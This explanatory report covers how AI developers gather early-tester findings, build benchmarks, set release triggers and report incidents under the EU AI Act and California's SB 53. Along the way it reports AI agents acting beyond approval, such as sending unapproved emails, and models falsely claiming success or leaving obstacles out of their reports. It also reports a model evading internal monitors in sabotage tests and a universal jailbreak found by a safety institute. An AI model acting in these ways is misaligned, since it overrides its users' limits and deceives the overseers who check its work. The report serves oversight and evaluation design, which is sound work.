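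MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, takes a more standardised approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark it released in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, and grades a model on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The first version had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official tests. MLCommons commissioned the prompts rather than collecting them from business trials. Each prompt is a single message, so the test cannot show whether an agent will send an email without approval halfway through a task.

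| Benchmark or programme | What it measures | What firms contribute | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigLaw Bench | Quality | Harvey's legal tasks and expertise | Scores and a public version of the tasks |
| XBOW's web exploit benchmark | Capability | XBOW's own tests | XBOW's account of the results |
| ExploitBench | Capability | Model access and credits from Anthropic | Code, test environments, and logs for public models |
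| ExploitGym | Capability | Model access, comments and some help with experiments from AI developers | Method and scores |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot | Safety and quality of applications | Working applications and staff knowledge | Lessons and case studies |
| AILuminate | Safety | Expertise from member companies | Grades and some of the prompts |

None of these routes appears to have turned a business tester's report of an agent exceeding its instructions into a public test.

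### Ways to share without exposing a client

The feed supplier could send an outside builder the case with the invented twins. A rewritten case is the most useful thing to share, because the builder can run it on any model. But it doesn't show how often the situation arises, and the builder has to trust that the supplier kept the details that caused the failure. It would help if the supplier noted that the original model still failed in about 5% of runs after the rewriting.

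Categories with counts are less sensitive. The supplier might report "acted on an ambiguous search result: 3 failures in 60 opportunities". The builder can use the count to weight this kind of failure appropriately but cannot reconstruct the situation from it. A category can still identify a tester when the group is small. For example, "tube feeding" would identify the only tester that supplies feeding-tube patients. Merging that category with other medical orders protects the supplier but makes it less clear what the agent did.

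A third party can keep the cases private and run them on every developer's model, as MLCommons does with its official prompts. This stops developers from training on the cases beforehand, but it also means outside experts can't spot badly written ones. To test a model, the third party has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. It should therefore insist on zero data retention, or at least a promise not to read the prompts or train on them, and replace some of the cases every year.

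Delaying release gives a firm time to repair its systems and makes it harder to link a case to a current client. But a test published a year later may contain only problems that new models have already overcome. Anthropic calls published software flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do, because details appear only after the usual waiting period. Any delay in a trial contract should have an end date, since a firm with an embarrassing case will usually want to wait longer.

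The supplier could combine these methods by sharing its counts immediately, giving 20 rewritten cases to a third party for hidden tests, and letting the builder publish half of them after six months. The hospital would still have to agree if any detail could identify a patient, and the supplier would need a contract that allows it to publish results.

### Public chats as a substitute for private data

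Builders who can't get business data may turn to public conversations. WildChat, the collection that Yu and colleagues used, contains about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed in return to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat conversations could replace OpenAI's private data in Deployment Simulation, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in old conversations. They used 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three GPT-5-series models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

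Outside researchers are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct, such as lying about tool use, rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

These are good results for chats that are two or three years old, but much less encouraging for business agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the comparison with five OpenAI models. In the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

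Even the 2.44 figure measures only how well old consumer chats predict newer ChatGPT conversations, since the study's private data included no Enterprise or API traffic. Public chats are probably a reasonable substitute when an employee asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter or explain a spreadsheet formula, but they are a poor one for the insurer's agent. A typical WildChat conversation has no mail tool and no rule about waiting for approval, so a researcher could generate a million replies without seeing the model send an unapproved email.

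Sheahan and Carroll recommend that AI companies check open datasets, including new datasets of agents' work, against private data. Business testers could contribute rewritten sessions to such a dataset, and the developer could compare failure rates on the dataset with those from the trial. Publishing the difference would let benchmark builders judge how far to trust the dataset.

### Conflicts of interest and safeguards

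Early access can reward a benchmark builder by letting it publish results before its competitors. The builder may then hesitate to criticise the developer, who decides whether to invite it again. Credits for testing can also be worth a lot of money. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, so its 123 runs in the main comparison cost about $25,000. Anthropic provided credits for testing its models.

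Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic took no part in the measurements or their interpretation. Grading by program also leaves less room for favouritism than a judge's opinion would. However, Lee and Brumley published full logs only for the public models, and few outsiders can use Mythos Preview, so the benchmark's most striking result is the hardest to check.

ExploitGym's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Wang and colleagues report that the academic authors developed the benchmark and its methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged model access and helped with some experiments. Two of the Anthropic co-authors also helped write the company's post about the results, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Even if every number in it is correct, the post is a developer's account of a benchmark its staff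 helped to write.

Private testing before publication causes a different problem, because a developer can try many versions and announce only the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of two percentage points. The best of the ten scores will, on average, be about three points too high through luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before it released Llama 4. The ranking's operators replied that other developers are not treated unfairly when one chooses to submit more versions. This answers the complaint about equal access, but readers still need to know how many versions a developer tested before publishing a score.

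A tester may also sell products built on the model it scores. Harvey (2026) announced Opus 4.6's 90.2% score in the post that introduced the model to its own customers. A high score makes the product more attractive, but Harvey also has a strong reason to measure accurately, because lawyers will complain if the model is bad. Harvey has published low scores too. Tests run by outsiders are a better safeguard than a promise of impartiality, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark now has a version run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, in which Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2% of the tasks.

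Before testing begins, the builder and the developer should agree in writing which version of the model counts, how the builder will grade it, and when the results will appear. The developer may correct factual errors and ask the builder to remove dangerous details, but it should not be able to block a bad score. It should also promise access for a fixed period, whatever the results. The builder should publish the number of private runs, any payments or free credits, and any products it sells that use the model. If a score still depends on access that no outsider can get, a second team should repeat at least a sample of the runs under the same secrecy rules.

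## Using the findings in the release decision and publishing them

Outside benchmark builders may need months to turn a finding into a test. The developer has to use the same finding much sooner, when it decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what protections. If the insurer's agent still sends unapproved emails, the developer can retrain the model, block outgoing mail until a handler approves it, sell the agent only to firms that have such a block, postpone the launch or cancel this version.

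### Fixes, safeguards, narrower access, delays and cancellations

Developers took all of these steps in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable Sol. After finding that both models had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to extracts quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to customers separately approved for Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work.

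The clearest case of a company's report changing a release began with Amazon's warning to the US government about Claude Fable 5. After the government imposed restrictions in June, Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, and the government lifted the limits on Fable 5. Customers later regained access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version, but in smaller numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The same warning would have been less disruptive for everyone if it had come before the launch.

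OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An insurer would notice this kind of fault if its agent sent unapproved emails.

Cancelling one version does not guarantee a better replacement. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Its replacement, GPT-6.2, did about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

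### Setting the triggers before the trial

A developer should decide before the beta test starts which findings would change its release plans. If it waits until a bad finding appears, it may have to judge how serious the problem is a week before launch, when it has already paid for advertising.

OpenAI already does this for the most dangerous abilities. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of capability in advance, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also requires new models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). These rules are about severe harm, and an unapproved promise to pay for a burst pipe would not come close to any of them. A business trial needs triggers for smaller failures too. For the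 insurer's agent, they might look like this:

| Finding | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed failure that could injure somebody | Switch off the feature for all testers that day; release it only after a fix passes the agreed test | The head of safety, alone |
| The agent acts without approval in more than one in 1,000 test runs | Retrain the model, or release it without permission to send mail | The heads of safety and product |
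| Two firms report the same costly failure | Add a block in the software and warn the other testers | The head of product |
| The agent keeps to its limits less well in each new checkpoint, and nobody knows why | Delay the release | The chief executive, after written advice from the head of safety |
| Serious failures in unrelated tasks persist after retraining | Cancel this version | The chief executive, after the same advice |

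The numbers are judgement calls. It matters more that one person can stop a feature and that nobody can restart it alone. An executive who overrules the advice should have to write down why, because a written reason is much harder to forget when the failure recurs.

The trial must also end early enough for the developer to act. Suppose staff need two working days to check a serious report, three to find the cause, six to retrain the model and four to repeat the evaluations. If testers then use the new version for ten working days, the whole process takes 25 working days, or five weeks. A serious report that arrives in the last five weeks before launch can lead to a filter or narrower permissions, but not to a retrained and properly tested model unless the developer delays the launch.

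Repeating the tests is often easy. By the rule of three, staff need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If each run takes ten minutes and staff can do 50 at once, the runs take ten hours. Staff cannot speed up ordinary use in this way, so observing ten days of it at an insurer takes ten days.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK AI Security Institute could verify its final safeguards. The institute had found a universal jailbreak, which took experts six hours to develop and got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented the institute from confirming that the final set-up worked. OpenAI's system card reports that the final safeguards blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks from separate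 red-teaming campaigns, which is some reassurance but doesn't replace the institute's check.

### Candid testers and fixed launch dates

Developers say candid feedback from early customers shapes the model they release. This is plausible for a trial that lasts months. But Harvey, Shopify and the other early customers had Opus 4.6 for only days before its launch, so their complaints may have influenced the next model more than that one.

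The testers may not want a delay either. One customer quoted in OpenAI's launch material for businesses was adding Astra to Devin, a coding agent, "on launch day". A company in this position has its own announcement to make and customers waiting. If it finds a fault in the last week before launch, it has good reason to report it but almost no reason to ask for a delay. Developers should therefore ask testers for the facts of a failure and let somebody whose income doesn't depend on the launch date decide whether to delay.

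Developers sometimes act cautiously despite commercial pressure. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. Shortly before its stock market debut, Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer than earlier models and with new kinds of evaluation, according to Dianne Penn, who leads its research product management. "Pacing is not like pausing," she told reporters. Both companies were under heavy public scrutiny after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so their caution is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an unpublicised complaint from an insurer.

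### The GPT-5.5 system card

OpenAI mentions its early-access partners once in the GPT-5.5 card, in the introduction, where it writes that it "collected feedback on real use cases from nearly 200 early-access partners before release". It doesn't attribute any of the card's findings to them.

The card credits many findings to other outsiders. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the model reasoned well about biology and usually steered risky questions towards safer answers. Irregular, a security firm, measured a success rate of 26% on CyScenarioBench, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI can evidently publish practical feedback from outsiders too, since the card credits the Cyber Frontier Risk Council with advice on which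 legitimate security work the safeguards might block, such as checking that a patch works.

The partners may still have found problems. OpenAI may have turned their reports into evaluations without naming the source, promised them confidentiality, or asked them only whether the model was useful. A reader can't tell, and the number 200 does not strengthen the model's safety record.

### What early testers say at launch

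The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), gives early testers much more space, and all their comments are favourable. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, praised the model's "serious conceptual clarity" after it matched an engineer's rewrite of a faulty app. Michael Truell of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said GPT-5.5 was more persistent than GPT-5.4 and less likely to stop early. An engineer at Nvidia compared losing access to it with having a limb amputated.

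Some of these accounts are informative. Shipper gave the model a problem with a known solution that GPT-5.4 had failed to find, which is a decent small test of capability. Persistence can also be a safety finding, since the same card attributes GPT-5.5's higher pass rate in simulated attacks to its "persistence at exploitation". Apollo's result makes the praise for finished code harder to interpret, because a model that falsely claims success can also seem to stop early less often. The quotations don't show how often the testers checked such claims.

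Cursor sold access to OpenAI's models and GPT-5.5 ran on Nvidia's chips, so neither Cursor nor Nvidia would gain much by listing faults on OpenAI's launch page.

Anthropic's publications similarly use early testers' reports to describe performance and external tests as evidence on risk. The summary of Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub says that early testers "saw large jumps in performance on their most complex work". The Opus 5.5 system card cites external tests of the model's ability to do AI research, whose results agreed with Anthropic's own assessment. According to the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR ran such tests. Early testers of Fable 5.2 reported clearer communication and better judgement on ambiguous research tasks, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Better judgement could mean that the model asks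 before acting, which would interest the insurer, or only that it draws better conclusions from a messy spreadsheet.

Specialist evaluators are also getting firmer rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announces on-site assessments by the research organisations Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. It sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Most business testers could use the same protections, which don't require expertise in AI research.

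### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 9to5Mac compared this rollout with the staged release of GPT-5.6. On September 8, AWS announced that business customers could use the model through Amazon's cloud (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

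In its public account of those first days, OpenAI describes customers using Astra to optimise computer chips, spot discrepancies in financial statements and produce presentations closer to their brand. These examples provide little evidence about safety. OpenAI may have learned a good deal more than it published.

Five days of use can reveal a common fault but not an error in a month-end report. More importantly, OpenAI announced the second step on the same day as the first. It could still have stopped if something had gone badly wrong, but it published no condition that the first organisations' experience had to meet before the second step went ahead. In November, OpenAI followed a slower version of the same pattern with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to a small vetted group and planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers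 over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A staged release gives better evidence when each stage must meet set conditions before the next begins. The developer might start with 40 firms and admit the next 400 only when the test has run for at least 20 working days, the firms have completed at least 5,000 sessions in which the agent could have exceeded its permissions, and no failure that could injure somebody remains unresolved.

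OpenAI has one source of evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. It monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour, as it does inside the company. But it found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage in tests. An absence of alerts is therefore not enough reason to move to the next stage.

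Readers should also compare a card's versions. In the card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised continued testing and coordination with partners and listed five main safety points. The card for general release lists six, with the same risk ratings. For Astra, OpenAI (2026) logged a correction to a set of health scores on September 22 after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. Developers could use similar change logs to record what business testers find after the launch.

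### Which failures the developer must report

Some findings go to the authorities whatever the contract says. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for the first report. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

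- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The Code also commits developers to monitoring their models after release. Its suggested methods include collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels, so a good business trial already has most of what this monitoring requires.

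California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower set of events, which it calls critical safety incidents. The first two types are death or bodily injury resulting from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which doesn't require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

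A failure in a limited trial can be a reportable incident under both the AI Act and SB 53. The Code covers the model's entire life cycle, and the AI Act's exemption for testing before market release does not cover tests in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). Providers that test high-risk systems under Article 60 must also report serious incidents that occur during the test. SB 53 does not limit critical safety incidents to released models, and reports under it must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

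Most trial failures will still fall below the threshold, as the running examples show. The answers below are only a rough guide and assume that the model is large enough to be covered by both laws.

| What happens in the trial | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends an unapproved email about a burst pipe | No report | No report |
| A pharmacist stops the wrong feed before delivery | No report, because no serious harm occurred | No report |
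| The feed reaches the child, who becomes seriously ill | Within 15 days | Probably no report, since a mix-up is hardly a loss of control |
| The agent breaks into another company's network | Within five days, if the breach is serious | Only if it also meets one of the four definitions |
| The agent deceives the developer's monitors and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Within 15 days, if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk |

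The second row is the most worrying because neither law requires anyone to report a near miss, such as an order that a pharmacist happened to catch, even though it is excellent evidence about the model. The contract therefore has to require testers to report near misses to the developer. It should also give them one working day to report actual harm, because the Code's deadlines do not start until the developer knows about the harm.

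A tester in California can report a critical safety incident directly to the state instead of relying on the developer, because SB 53 accepts reports from members of the public. The law also requires large developers to describe how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to publish what ordinary business testers found.

### How to judge a claim of early access testing

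The eight questions in the table are enough to judge most published claims. The last column applies them to OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5, using the system card and the launch post.

| Question | Why it matters | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How many firms took part, and of what kind? | A fault in claims handling won't appear if every tester writes software | Nearly 200 partners; no breakdown, though the post quotes software makers, a drug discovery company and academics |
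| Which version did they use? | A later version may have new faults | Not stated |
| How long did they have it? | Some errors take weeks to appear | "Before release"; no dates |
| How much did they use it? | Without a number of sessions, nobody can estimate a failure rate | "Real use cases"; no number |
| Which safeguards and permissions were on? | Filters can change a result completely | Not stated for the partners, though the card gives this detail for SecureBio |
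| What failures did they find? | Praise is not a safety finding | None credited to them |
| What did the developer change as a result? | A finding that changes nothing may have arrived too late | No change credited to them |
| What were they forbidden to disclose? | Silence may be contractual | Not stated |

OpenAI's statement answers half of the first question and very little of the rest. It is good evidence that many outsiders used GPT-5.5 before its release, but it is no evidence that the model behaved safely while they did.

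A much better statement would take one paragraph and need not name any firms. An invented example might read, "From March 2 to April 10, 180 companies, including 30 in health and finance, ran 42,000 sessions on two checkpoints with standard safeguards. They reported 61 confirmed failures, of which four could have injured somebody. We retrained the model to fix three and removed the feature that caused the fourth. Testers may publish their own accounts from today."
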